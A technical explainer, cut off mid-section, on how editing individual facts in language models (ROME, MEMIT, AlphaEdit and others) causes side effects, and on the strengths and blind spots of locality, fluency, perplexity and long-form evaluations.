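# Side Effects of Editing Facts in Language Models

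## What a fact edit changes and what it should leave alone

Fact editing, also called knowledge editing or model editing, is a family of techniques for changing a trained language model's answer to one factual question without retraining the model. Models pick up errors from their training text, facts go out of date, and retraining a large model to correct a single fact is far too expensive, so an editor makes a small change instead. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which alters one weight matrix in one layer. It took about two seconds per fact on GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

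Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Louvre, located in, Paris). An edit tries to replace the object, changing the triple to (Louvre, located in, Rome). Much of the research deliberately uses false facts like this one, because a model is unlikely to prefer them before the edit, which makes a successful edit easy to see.

### Three groups of questions

Suppose the edited model now completes "The Louvre is in the city of" with "Rome". Every other request a user might make falls into one of three groups.

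- Paraphrases ask for the same fact in other words: "In which city does the Louvre stand?", or the same question about the "Musée du Louvre". These answers should change to Rome.
- Consequences follow from the new fact together with other facts. The Louvre's country should become Italy, and the Mona Lisa, which hangs in the Louvre, should now be in Rome too. These answers should also change.
- Everything else should stay as it was. This group holds the Louvre's architect, the location of the Eiffel Tower, arithmetic, the fluency of a generated letter and the refusal of a dangerous request.

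A side effect is a change in behaviour that the new fact does not logically require, so only changes in the third group count. If the model still places the Mona Lisa in Paris, the edit is incomplete, which is a separate fault.

Incomplete edits are common. In *Editing the Mind of Giants*, a survey of editing failures, Hsueh, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected accuracies for ROME of about 51% on questions one reasoning step away from the edited fact and about 46% on questions that reverse the relation. Plain fine-tuning scored about 1% on the one-step questions. Reversal is hard for ROME because it stores an association in only one direction, so "The Louvre is in Rome" and "A famous museum in Rome is the Louvre" need two edits.

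The line between the second and third groups is less clear than the definition suggests. Hsueh and colleagues give the example of an edit that moves the Louvre to London and makes the model more likely to mention Big Ben whenever a text mentions the Louvre. They count this as unintended. Yet Meng and colleagues praised a similar change after they used ROME to move Liberty Island to Scotland. GPT-2-XL then wrote that the island's surroundings include Loch Lomond, which they took as a sign that the new fact had combined with old ones. Strictly, neither Big Ben nor Loch Lomond follows from the edit, though some change of surroundings does. An auditor should therefore write down which answers ought to change before looking at the edited model's output, because otherwise the output will influence how they sort the changes.

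### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Most fact-editing methods are based on a particular account of where a model stores its facts. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. The feed-forward part multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

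Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading those two matrices as a lookup table. Each row of the first matrix is a key that responds to some pattern in the text, and the matching row of the second is the value that the layer adds to its output when that key responds. To test this, they sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, retrieved the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key; one key in the top layer, for example, responded to passages about television shows. But a layer's output usually combines many rows. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 keys in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction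 of every individual row. Researchers still use the same decomposition, for instance in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

ROME uses a coarser version for editing, treating the whole second matrix, W, as the memory. The key k is the entire vector that enters W when the model processes the last token of the subject, and the value is the output vector Wk. On this view, "Louvre" produces a key, and W maps that key to a value that encodes properties of the Louvre, including its location in Paris, for later layers to use.

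Meng and colleagues chose the layer to edit using a procedure they named causal tracing. They took 1,000 facts that GPT-2-XL completed correctly and added noise to the subject's tokens, which cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored internal states to their clean values to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token, ten layers at a time, recovered up to 6.6 points in the middle layers, while restoring attention outputs at the same token recovered 1.6. The locate-then-edit family is named for this approach of finding the layers that seem to hold a fact and then solving for a weight change there.

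### The ROME update

With the layer fixed, ROME computes the new matrix W′ in a single formula:

W′ = W + (v∗ − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

- W is the second feed-forward matrix of the chosen layer before the edit.
- k is the subject's key. ROME averages it over several short random prefixes, so that the edit holds in different contexts.
- v∗ is the new value. An optimiser searches for a vector which, put in place of the layer's output at the subject's last token, makes the model predict "Rome". A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Louvre is a" close to the original.
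- C is a square matrix of statistics about the keys that occur in ordinary text. Formally C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys already stored in W.
- The raised T turns a column vector into a row, and C⁻¹ is the inverse of C.

The term v∗ − Wk is the gap between the value the edit calls for and the value W currently returns for k. When W′ multiplies k, the fraction's remaining factors cancel to 1, so the full gap is added and the output is exactly v∗. For any other key q, the edit adds the same gap scaled by (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk). This number is rarely zero, so an edit about the Louvre can also change the output for other subjects.

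The purpose of C is to keep the number small for ordinary inputs. Nobody can list the keys that a model stored during training, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 key vectors, which they recorded from all kinds of tokens while running Wikipedia articles through the model. C⁻¹k gives little weight to directions that are common among those keys, so the update mostly affects directions that ordinary text seldom uses. Among all matrices that send k to v∗, W′ is the best least-squares fit to the old keys and values. The derivation assumes that training had already made W the best least-squares fit to them, which is a convenient idealisation, and the method protects old facts only on average.

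The released ROME code departed from this formula. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that it used the averaged key in some places and the key of the bare prompt in others. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found the same mismatch and showed that for certain subjects it shrinks the denominator almost to zero, which makes the update so large that a single edit can wreck the model. Some of the damage that early papers reported for ROME therefore comes from this bug.

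### Other editors

MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extends the idea to many facts at once. It spreads the change over several neighbouring layers (six in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model) and solves for all the new facts together. MEMIT balances errors on new facts against errors on old ones, with a weight the user sets, whereas ROME forces the new value exactly.

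*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a filter to this kind of update. It estimates the keys of knowledge worth preserving from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, then removes every part of the weight change that would act on those keys. In theory, this leaves their outputs unchanged. In practice, the method treats directions that the keys use very little as unused, so the protection is approximate. It also covers only the knowledge that the sample represents.

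Meta-learned editors train a second network to produce the weight change. MEND, from *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), takes the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would apply for the new fact and transforms it into a more targeted update. The second network learns to edit one set of starting weights, and *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) describes how MEND performs worse as successive edits move the model further from those weights.

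Constrained fine-tuning, the simplest approach, trains the model on the new fact by gradient descent but caps how far any weight may move. It comes from *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (2020), whose experiments on BERT, an early language model, showed that training without the cap destroyed facts outside the edit set. Its abbreviation is FT-L or FT+L, and sometimes just FT, although in the ROME experiments FT means fine-tuning without a cap.

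Memory-based editors leave the original weights unchanged. SERAC stores the edits and uses a classifier to decide whether a question concerns one of them. If it does, a separate model answers the question. GRACE and MELO add small components that activate when an input resembles a stored edit. These methods can still cause side effects, since they can apply an edit to the wrong question.

### Single, batch and sequential editing

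Most early results come from single editing, in which researchers apply one edit to a fresh model, test it, and restore the original weights before editing the next fact. Batch editing writes many facts in one update. In sequential editing, each edit starts from the weights left by the previous one, so the changes accumulate.

"Five thousand edits" can therefore mean one edit to each of 5,000 fresh copies of a model, or 5,000 edits made in sequence to the same copy. Gupta and colleagues tested the same 5,000 edits both ways on GPT-J. With the original ROME code, 99.9% of edits succeeded by the usual score when each was made to a fresh copy, but only 62.4% did when they were made in sequence. With the corrected code, the figures were 99.7% and 97.9%, so a bug in the original code caused much of the gap. Even with the corrected code, though, the model lost general ability as edits accumulated.

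Many recent studies combine batch and sequential editing. A common set-up for AlphaEdit writes 2,000 facts in twenty consecutive batches of 100. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) instead used MEMIT to edit 2,000 facts in GPT-J one at a time, which is a harder test of how well the model withstands accumulated edits. The total number of edits also matters. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, found that AlphaEdit was stable up to 3,000 sequential edits, as its developers had reported, but degraded after about 5,000.

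### Edit success, paraphrase success and the two datasets

Before looking for side effects, an auditor needs to know that the edit worked. On CounterFact, the dataset that Meng and colleagues built for ROME, edit success (also called efficacy) is the share of cases in which the edited model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. Paraphrase success (also called generalisation) is the same measure on reworded prompts.

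The comparison involves only two words, so an edit would count as a success if the model gave "Rome" a slightly higher probability than "Paris", even if it gave "Vienna" a higher probability than both. Unedited GPT-2-XL already gave the false object the higher probability in 22.2% of cases, so any report needs to include the score before editing. Paraphrase success measures whether the edit carries over to other wordings of the fact. In the ROME experiments of 2022, constrained fine-tuning on GPT-2-XL reached 99.1% edit success but only 48.7% paraphrase success, compared with 100.0% and 96.4% for ROME.

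CounterFact contains 21,919 false facts. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It includes two paraphrases, a set of openings for free text, and ten neighbourhood prompts about other institutions that really have their headquarters in Ankara. The standard locality score is calculated from these neighbourhood prompts. The second common dataset, zsRE, consists of questions with true answers, such as the year the Swiss tank Panzer 58 entered service. Each record has a rephrased question and one unrelated question drawn at random. Scoring on zsRE is stricter because the new answer must be the model's top prediction. These scores should also be compared with a baseline from the unedited model, which Suresh and Hariharan measured at 37.0% for Llama-3-8B.

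### The kinds of side effect and the order of checks

Hsueh and colleagues sort the known damage into changes to knowledge that the edit did not target and loss of general ability. Demographic bias and safety behaviour belong on the list as well. It makes sense to begin with tests that are cheap or catch gross failure, because a model that can no longer form sentences will fail the finer checks for an uninteresting reason. For the Louvre edit, the order would be:

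1. The standard locality test. Does the model still put the Eiffel Tower in Paris?
2. Generated text. Does it repeat "Rome Rome Rome", or has its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) shot up?
3. General benchmarks, run before and after the edit, for abilities such as reading comprehension and reasoning.
4. Confidence and use of evidence. A correct answer can survive with much less probability behind it, or the model may stop following a passage supplied in the prompt.
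5. Facts about other entities that the neighbourhood prompts do not cover, including Rome itself.
6. The Louvre's other facts, such as its architect, its collection and its being a museum at all.
7. Demographic bias, where the edit concerns a person. A new birthplace for one politician should not alter what the model writes about that politician's religion or gender.
8. Refusals and other safety behaviour, on requests that have nothing to do with museums.

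## Running the standard locality test and knowing what it misses

The standard locality test uses neighbourhood prompts, such as the question about the Eiffel Tower after the Louvre edit, because damage seems most likely on facts that resemble the edited one. The test needs only a few probabilities per prompt, so it takes little compute and catches crude damage quickly. However, many edits that change the model substantially still pass.

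### Neighbourhood prompts and their two scores

The first record in CounterFact changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. To build its neighbourhood prompts, the dataset's creators kept the relation and the old object, found other people whose mother tongue is French, and put each name into a paraphrase of the question. The ten resulting prompts include "The native language of Montesquieu is" and "Maurice Genevoix, speaker of". After the edit, the model should still complete all ten with "French".

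Researchers calculate two scores from the edited model's probabilities on these prompts:

- Neighbourhood Score is the share of prompts on which P(French) is greater than P(English).
- Neighbourhood Magnitude is the average of P(French) − P(English).

A high Neighbourhood Score and a high Neighbourhood Magnitude suggest a well-contained edit. Neither is at its maximum before the edit, so an auditor has to run the same prompts on the unedited model first. Unedited GPT-J has a Neighbourhood Score of 0.83 and a Neighbourhood Magnitude of only 0.07. The magnitude is low because the model usually assigns most of the probability to words other than the two objects, and the test ignores those words.

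### A perfect score on a changed model

Suppose the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the Louvre edit changes the next-word probabilities as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Next word | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Rome | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| the | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| France | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Italy | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| everything else | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The model still gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Rome", so the Neighbourhood Score is 1 before and after the edit. The Neighbourhood Magnitude also stays at 0.18. But 62% of the probability has moved, and the model's most likely continuation now puts the Eiffel Tower in Italy. A collapsed model that produces gibberish can also get a perfect Neighbourhood Score if it ranks the old object above the new one.

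### Mentioning the edited subject

In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) started from a failure that the neighbourhood prompts could not reveal. They used ROME to edit GPT-2-medium, a 355-million-parameter model, so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. Once a text had mentioned the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". It also gave more weight to related words such as "Vatican". The researchers called such associations "loud facts". Later work links errors of this kind to attention drift, in which the model attends too much to the edited subject.

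Ordinary neighbourhood prompts never mention the edited subject. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore put the edit statement in front of each one, which gives "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The correct answer is still "French". They called the resulting benchmark CounterFact+ and ran it on GPT-2-medium, GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, making one edit at a time. These are the Neighbourhood Scores for GPT-J:

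| Model | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Gap to unedited model on CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 | – |
| FT-L (constrained fine-tuning) | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

On plain CounterFact, the three editors score within three points of each other, with MEMIT first. When the edit statement is added to the prompt, FT-L comes first and ROME falls well below the 0.5 expected by chance, which means the model usually prefers the edited object even for people unrelated to the edit. The pattern was stronger on GPT-2-XL, where ROME fell from 0.76 to 0.14 and MEMIT from 0.77 to 0.32.

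The model will often state an edited fact before it is asked about something else, even if users rarely do. If someone asks where the Louvre is, the answer "Rome" becomes part of the model's input for the next question.

### Allowing for the effect of the prompt

The unedited model's score also dropped by 20 points, which editing cannot explain. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suggested recency bias, a tendency to favour words that appeared near the end of the prompt. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, later measured this more generally on GPT-2-XL and four Llama models. Any word in the context, even a random one such as "Promotion", became more likely as the next word, often by a factor of 10 to 100. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. In one test, almost the same as CounterFact+, they wrote "Japan is in Africa" and then asked which continent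 Greece is on.

CounterFact+ puts the word "English" into every Darrieux prompt, so some of the drop would happen to any model. We should therefore compare each edited model with the unedited model on the same prompts. ROME's raw drop is 46 points, but its gap from the unedited model is 30 points on CounterFact+, up from 4 on plain CounterFact. MEMIT's gap grows from 1 point to 23, and FT-L's from 4 to 9.

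The subtraction is approximate because it assumes that the effects of the edit and the prompt add up, although an edit might make a model more sensitive to the prompt. The results of Niu and colleagues also suggest that the subtraction may understate the side effects of editing. The edit statement is false for the unedited model but matches what the edited model has stored, so it may distract the unedited model more.

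Neighbourhood Magnitude is a useful second measure. For unedited GPT-J, it rose from 0.07 to 0.11 when the edit statement was added to the prompt, perhaps because the statement made clear that the answer should be a language. It fell from 0.05 to −0.12 for ROME and from 0.07 to −0.02 for MEMIT, but rose to 0.09 for FT-L. The prompt alone cannot explain the drops for ROME and MEMIT, since adding the same statement raised the unedited model's score.

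FT-L's good locality result also needs careful interpretation, because FT-L is much worse than ROME at carrying an edit over to paraphrases, and a weak edit is less likely to affect other facts. The ROME figures predate the discovery of the bug in its code, so the corrected version may do better.

Running CounterFact+ requires little more than a second pass over the unedited model. Its main weakness is that the added sentence contains both the edited subject and the new object, so an auditor can't tell from a bad score which of them caused the error. The auditor can separate the two by adding a sentence that mentions only the subject, such as "I visited the Louvre yesterday."

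### Comparing the whole distribution

To cover words other than the two objects, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues added a third score, neighbourhood KL divergence. It compares the probability of every word w in the vocabulary before the edit, P(w), with its probability afterwards, P∗(w):

NKL = Σ P(w) log( P(w) / P∗(w) )

The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as the edited model gives less probability to words that the original favoured. In the Eiffel Tower example it is about 1.47, nearly all of it from the edited model's lower probabilities for "the" and "France". The score compares the two models on the same prompt, so it needs no separate baseline.

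On GPT-J, adding the edit statement multiplied the divergence by about 5 for ROME, 11 for MEMIT and 1.6 for FT-L. On GPT-2-XL, the factors were about 22, 31 and 1.3. MEMIT's factors are high partly because its divergence was so low without the statement. Even with the statement, its divergence on GPT-J was only about half of ROME's. The ratios are safer to use than the published absolute values, which are around a millionth. The code may have produced such small values by averaging over the vocabulary where the formula sums.

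There is no obvious threshold for an acceptable KL value. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) proposed top-k overlap, the share of the model's k most likely next words that stay in the top k after editing. With k = 1, this measures how often the most likely next word stays the same. When they used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in one batch, the Neighbourhood Score fell only from 89.3% to 87.7%, but the most likely next word stayed the same on just 76.8% of the neighbourhood prompts.

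They then varied the weight that MEMIT places on preserving old knowledge, from a hundredth to a hundred times its usual value. First-choice agreement ranged from 74.1% to 95.4%, while the Neighbourhood Score stayed between 87.1% and 89.7%. This is strong evidence that the standard score is insensitive to these changes. It is weaker evidence that the lost agreement matters to users, because a penalty on changes inside the model will almost inevitably reduce changes in its output. The first choice might also switch from "Paris" to "the" without any loss of knowledge. An auditor can check for this by generating and reading short answers to the prompts where the first choice changed.

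Calculating agreement scores requires the original model and access to its probabilities, which an outside auditor of a commercial system may not have. Edits that do nothing also score well. WISE, a memory-based editor, left 97.7% of first choices unchanged in the same comparison, but only 18.0% of its edits succeeded.

A simpler fix is to measure how far the probabilities of the two objects move. *CounterMoral* (2026), a benchmark for editing moral judgements, first used the standard locality metric from the EasyEdit software library and got identical scores in every comparison. It then switched to the absolute difference in token probabilities, which showed differences between the editors. Taking absolute values also prevents a gain on one neighbour from cancelling a loss on another, as can happen with Neighbourhood Magnitude. But this measure would still miss "Italy" in the example above.

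### Facts that the model never knew

A neighbourhood prompt is a poor test of preservation if the model did not know the answer before the edit. Liu and colleagues asked the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 test questions each from CounterFact and zsRE, and had another language model compare its answers with the correct ones. The answers agreed for 51% of the CounterFact questions and 33% of the zsRE questions. The model still got a Neighbourhood Score of 81.2% on the CounterFact facts it did not know, because a model can often choose the likelier of two answers without knowing the fact.

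zsRE has a further problem. Its usual score checks the answer one token at a time and supplies the correct earlier tokens as it goes, a practice called teacher forcing. Once the model has seen "Massachusetts", it can easily continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. Unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 40.6% on questions it could answer and 37.6% on those it could not, so the score barely registers knowledge at all. After 2,000 MEMIT edits it actually rose, from 38.5% to 43.4%, while the model's first choice survived on only 43.6% of the questions.

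The remedy is to keep only the facts that the model answers correctly before editing. This discards half or more of the test set, and someone has to judge the answers, because exact matching would reject a correct abbreviation such as "MIT". The discarded questions can still be used to measure first-choice agreement, which does not require the model's answer to be correct.

### Test facts that resemble the edits

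CounterFact draws its edits and its neighbourhood prompts from the same kind of encyclopaedic facts, so the test cannot detect damage to arithmetic or programming. The problem is worse with MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which usually protect a sample of Wikipedia text, because the test then measures the knowledge these methods are designed to protect most.

Locality scores can be higher for the more damaging of two editing methods, as in an experiment by Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Moir*. They made 2,000 edits to OLMo-2-Instruct with two versions of MEMIT, one protecting Wikipedia text and the other protecting the mixture of text the model was trained on. The second version left the model better at school mathematics (48.5% against 35.2%) and at writing code (23.8% against 14.0%), but its locality score was slightly lower (0.455 against 0.481).

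The obvious fix is to add prompts from other domains. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a three-level check for a related task, removing memorised text. The check tests other contexts that need the same words as the edit, measures KL divergence on random contexts, and then runs general benchmarks. Random contexts are a good addition to a fact-editing audit because they need no labelled answers, but they still need to include mathematics and code to avoid the same gap.

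General benchmarks take longer to run than neighbourhood prompts and do not replace them. An edited model can do well on locality but score at chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and it can also do well on MMLU but poorly on locality. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) compared editors on Llama-3-8B-Instruct using a locality set made from MMLU, and most scored about the same as the unedited model. Questions written to test locality showed clear differences between the editors.

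### Small samples and misleading averages

Ten prompts are too few to show that a single edit has few side effects. If a model passes all ten, its true failure rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 prompts with no failures. These figures assume independent prompts, but three of the ten prompts in the Darrieux record are about the politician François Bayrou, so the record covers only eight people. The narrow error margins in published papers apply to averages over many edits, not to any single edit. Running more prompts takes little computation, but finding enough true neighbours can be hard for an unusual relation.

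An average can hide a single disastrous edit. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 edits, each on a fresh copy of a model, and one edit lowers its copy's Neighbourhood Score from 0.80 to 0.50 while the other copies stay at 0.80. The average becomes 0.7997, which rounds to 0.80. This can happen in practice, since the original ROME code could destroy a model with a single edit. An auditor should therefore keep the result for every edit and report the worst few, along with the number that exceed a KL limit chosen in advance. The auditor should also retest the worst cases on fresh prompts, because extreme values vary a lot between samples. Averaging matters less in sequential editing, which produces only one final model, but a test at the end cannot show which edit caused the damage.

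### What researchers measure now

Recent papers have adopted these repairs unevenly. Fang and colleagues used the plain two-answer comparison for AlphaEdit in 2024, and *MetaKE* (2026) and *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) still define specificity that way. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does the same for its CounterFact tests.

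Some groups now use stricter scores. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) counts a CounterFact answer only if it is the model's top prediction. *HoReN* (2026) and *KLOD* (2026) compare the edited model's output with the original model's, token by token. *KLOD* also adds an average over five general benchmarks.

Fewer papers have adopted locality prompts that mention the edited subject. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) adds text before the prompt when testing whether an edit holds, but uses CounterFact's locality prompts unchanged. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) criticised locality tests for their narrow scope, but their benchmark, QAEdit, reuses the unrelated questions from zsRE.

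As a result, "specificity" and "locality" now refer to scores on different scales. On the CounterFact prompts used by Liu and colleagues, unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct gets 89.3% on the two-answer comparison, 21.3% if it has to produce the exact answer and, by definition, 100% for agreement with itself. The choice of score can also change which editor ranks first. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) scored four editors on GPT-J across all of CounterFact's test prompts combined. MEMIT came first when the model had to prefer the right answer to one alternative, and last when the right answer had to be its top prediction.

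## Checking generated text for repetition, perplexity spikes and collapse

The locality test covers only the first word or two after each prompt, so even a collapsed model can pass it. Other standard tests have the same flaw. Yang and colleagues noted in their 2025 critique of editing evaluations that the usual procedure cuts a model's output to the length of the expected answer, so a model that answers "Rome" and then produces gibberish gets full marks.

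An auditor can check longer text in two ways. The first is to have the edited model generate text and then score or read it, which shows what kind of damage the edit did. The second is to measure how well the model predicts text that people wrote. This is faster and gives one number per edit, but the auditor can learn little from that number about the kind of damage.

### Fluency and consistency scores

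Two automatic scores for generated text come from the ROME experiments of 2022. The fluency score measures repetition. It takes every two-word and three-word sequence in the text and calculates the entropy of each set:

H = −Σ f(k) log₂ f(k)

Here f(k) is the fraction of sequences equal to k. The score is a weighted average of the two entropies, and papers usually report it multiplied by 100.

If a model writes only "Rome Rome Rome", every sequence is the same and the score is 0. If it repeats "the city of Rome is" in a loop, there are five different sequences of each length in equal shares, which gives log₂ 5 = 2.32, or a score of 232. A 100-word text in which no sequence occurs twice scores about 662. In the ROME experiments, unedited GPT-J averaged 621.8, and fine-tuning without a cap lowered this to 387.8, a sign of heavy repetition. Scores are comparable only between texts of the same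 length, because the highest possible score rises with length, reaching about 763 for 200 words.

The consistency score measures whether generated text fits the new fact. After the Louvre edit, the model would continue a text that begins with "The Louvre", and the score would measure how similar the result is to reference texts about other things that really are in Rome. It is the cosine similarity of the texts' word counts, with less weight given to words that are common everywhere (TF-IDF). ROME raised the average on GPT-2-XL from 31.9 to 41.9. A higher score is evidence that the edit has reached free text, so the score mainly measures success. It reveals damage only when the output stops resembling an encyclopaedia, as with the fine-tuned GPT-J, whose repetitive text scored 24.6, compared with 29.8 before editing.

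Neither score depends on whether the sentences make sense. Shuffling the words of a good paragraph would leave the consistency score unchanged, because that score doesn't depend on word order, and would hardly lower the fluency score, because shuffling rarely creates repeated sequences. Human readers notice differences that these scores don't measure. In the same experiments, 15 volunteers compared texts for 50 edits and were 1.3 times less likely to rate ROME's text as more fluent than that of constrained fine-tuning, although the two editors' fluency scores on GPT-2-XL were almost identical, at 621.9 and 621.4.

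### Tests on whole passages

In *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) asked edited models to write two short articles per edit. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the first article is about the tower and the second about the Champ de Mars, the park beside it. Each prompt lists properties the article has to cover, such as the architect or the country. Raters then used a seven-point scale to judge whether the passages reflected the edit, kept the old facts, avoided contradictions, stayed on topic and sounded natural.

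In the study's human evaluation, computer science students rated 72 passages. A third came from unedited Llama-2-7b-chat, a third came from the same model after ROME edits, and the researchers wrote the rest as if the edits were true. The students preferred the human-written passages, and they rated the unedited model above the ROME-edited one on almost everything except reflecting the edit and staying on topic. They often disagreed with one another. Agreement was 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and only 0.21 on naturalness.

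To compare more editors, Rosati and colleagues trained a smaller model to imitate the ratings. These are its average scores for Llama-2-7b-chat after single edits. IKE, or in-context editing, puts the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights.

| Model | Reflects the edit | Keeps the subject's old facts | Stays on topic | Sounds natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.2 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
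| IKE | 4.7 | 3.4 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| MEND | 3.1 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| FT-L | 5.1 | 2.1 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| ROME | 5.4 | 1.9 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| MEMIT | 5.4 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 6.2 |

ROME and MEMIT made the text only slightly less natural, and constrained fine-tuning reduced naturalness somewhat more. For all three methods, scores on old facts fell far more than naturalness did. MEND scored well, but its edits barely showed in the text, which makes its scores less impressive. On GPT-J, ROME harmed the writing more, lowering naturalness from 5.4 to 4.4 and topicality from 5.4 to 4.1.

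The ratings for old facts probably overstate the damage. The raters' instructions gave "The Eiffel Tower is located in France" as an old fact that a passage placing the tower in Rome would violate. But an edit that moves the tower to Rome should also change that fact, so some of what Rosati and colleagues call factual drift is a correct result of the edit.

They also read 200 of the lowest-rated passages, which contained errors that no repetition score would catch:

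- A constrained fine-tuning edit that linked the politician Tony Benn to Boston produced a text in which he was born "to Boston and Boston".
- ROME and MEMIT sometimes dropped the spaces between words.
- After one MEMIT edit, the name of the actor Alain Delon changed to "Deloy" and then to "Deloyg" within a few sentences.
- After another, an article about Milan as the capital of Japan slowly turned into an article about Tokyo.
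- A text about the iPod credited the device to Nintendo and then, in the next sentence, to Apple.

These were the worst passages, so they show what can go wrong and say nothing about how often it does.

Scores on short answers did not predict these ratings. The strongest correlation between a short test and a long one was 0.17, and the correlations for keeping old facts lay between −0.08 and 0.05. The older automatic scores did no better. The consistency score had a correlation of 0.06 with human ratings of factual consistency, although this comparison is somewhat unfair, since the score was designed to measure agreement with the new fact and the raters judged agreement with old ones. The fluency score had a correlation of −0.57 with naturalness, meaning that passages with less repetition tended to sound less natural. A normal fluency score is therefore poor evidence that the text is good,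 though length may explain part of the negative correlation, because longer passages score higher whatever their quality.

The study covered only single edits on models released between 2019 and 2023, but it is still a useful template for auditors. They can ask the edited model for an article on the edited subject and another on something closely related, and read both.

### Perplexity on human text

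Reading takes too long when there are thousands of edits to check. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, proposed perplexity as a quick alarm. For a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 68 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct next tokens was about 1 in 68. GPT-2-XL has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of 50,257.

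Perplexity depends heavily on the text, so Yang and colleagues built a fixed test set called ME-PPL. It holds 10,000 English sentences averaging about 23 words. Half come from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, a quarter from the web corpus C4, and the rest from Wikipedia, news, books and a multilingual collection. ME-PPL also has subsets of 1,000 and 50 sentences. Before editing, GPT-2-XL had a perplexity of 68.4 on these texts, GPT-J 50.3 and Llama-2-7b 37.3.

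To test whether perplexity tracks ability, the researchers used various editors to produce 23 damaged versions of each model. Twenty had perplexities spread as evenly as possible between the original model's and 1,000, and the other three had perplexities near 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000. The researchers tested every version on physical common sense, everyday reasoning and predicting the last word of a passage. They also ran two question-answering tests and part of MMLU on the Llama-2 versions. Perplexity had a statistically significant rank correlation with every score. The correlation was weaker for the two question-answering tests because those scores reached their lowest level while perplexity was still rising.

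This is good evidence that a very high perplexity means a ruined model. It is weaker evidence about what small rises mean, because a sample that ranges from healthy models to ruined ones will show a strong correlation almost automatically.

Two edits to GPT-2-XL show how the older scores can mislead. The unedited model scored 70.8% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two choices per question, so guessing gives 50%.

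| Edit | Locality | Consistency | Fluency | Perplexity | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the software Motion: Apple to Microsoft | 1 | 69.1 | 612.3 | 6,274.7 | 54.6% |
| Headquarters of Vanderbilt University: Nashville to Toronto | 0 | 43.7 | 642.7 | 68.4 | 70.8% |

The Motion edit got a perfect locality score, a high consistency score and a fluency score only 5% below the Vanderbilt edit's, yet it left the model little better than guessing. The Vanderbilt edit failed the locality test completely but did not measurably worsen perplexity or PIQA performance. Yang and colleagues chose these two cases deliberately, so the cases show that the scores can be misleading, but not how often. The Vanderbilt result doesn't show that the locality test is wrong, because an edit can change the answer to an unrelated question without harming general ability.

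### Collapse after one edit

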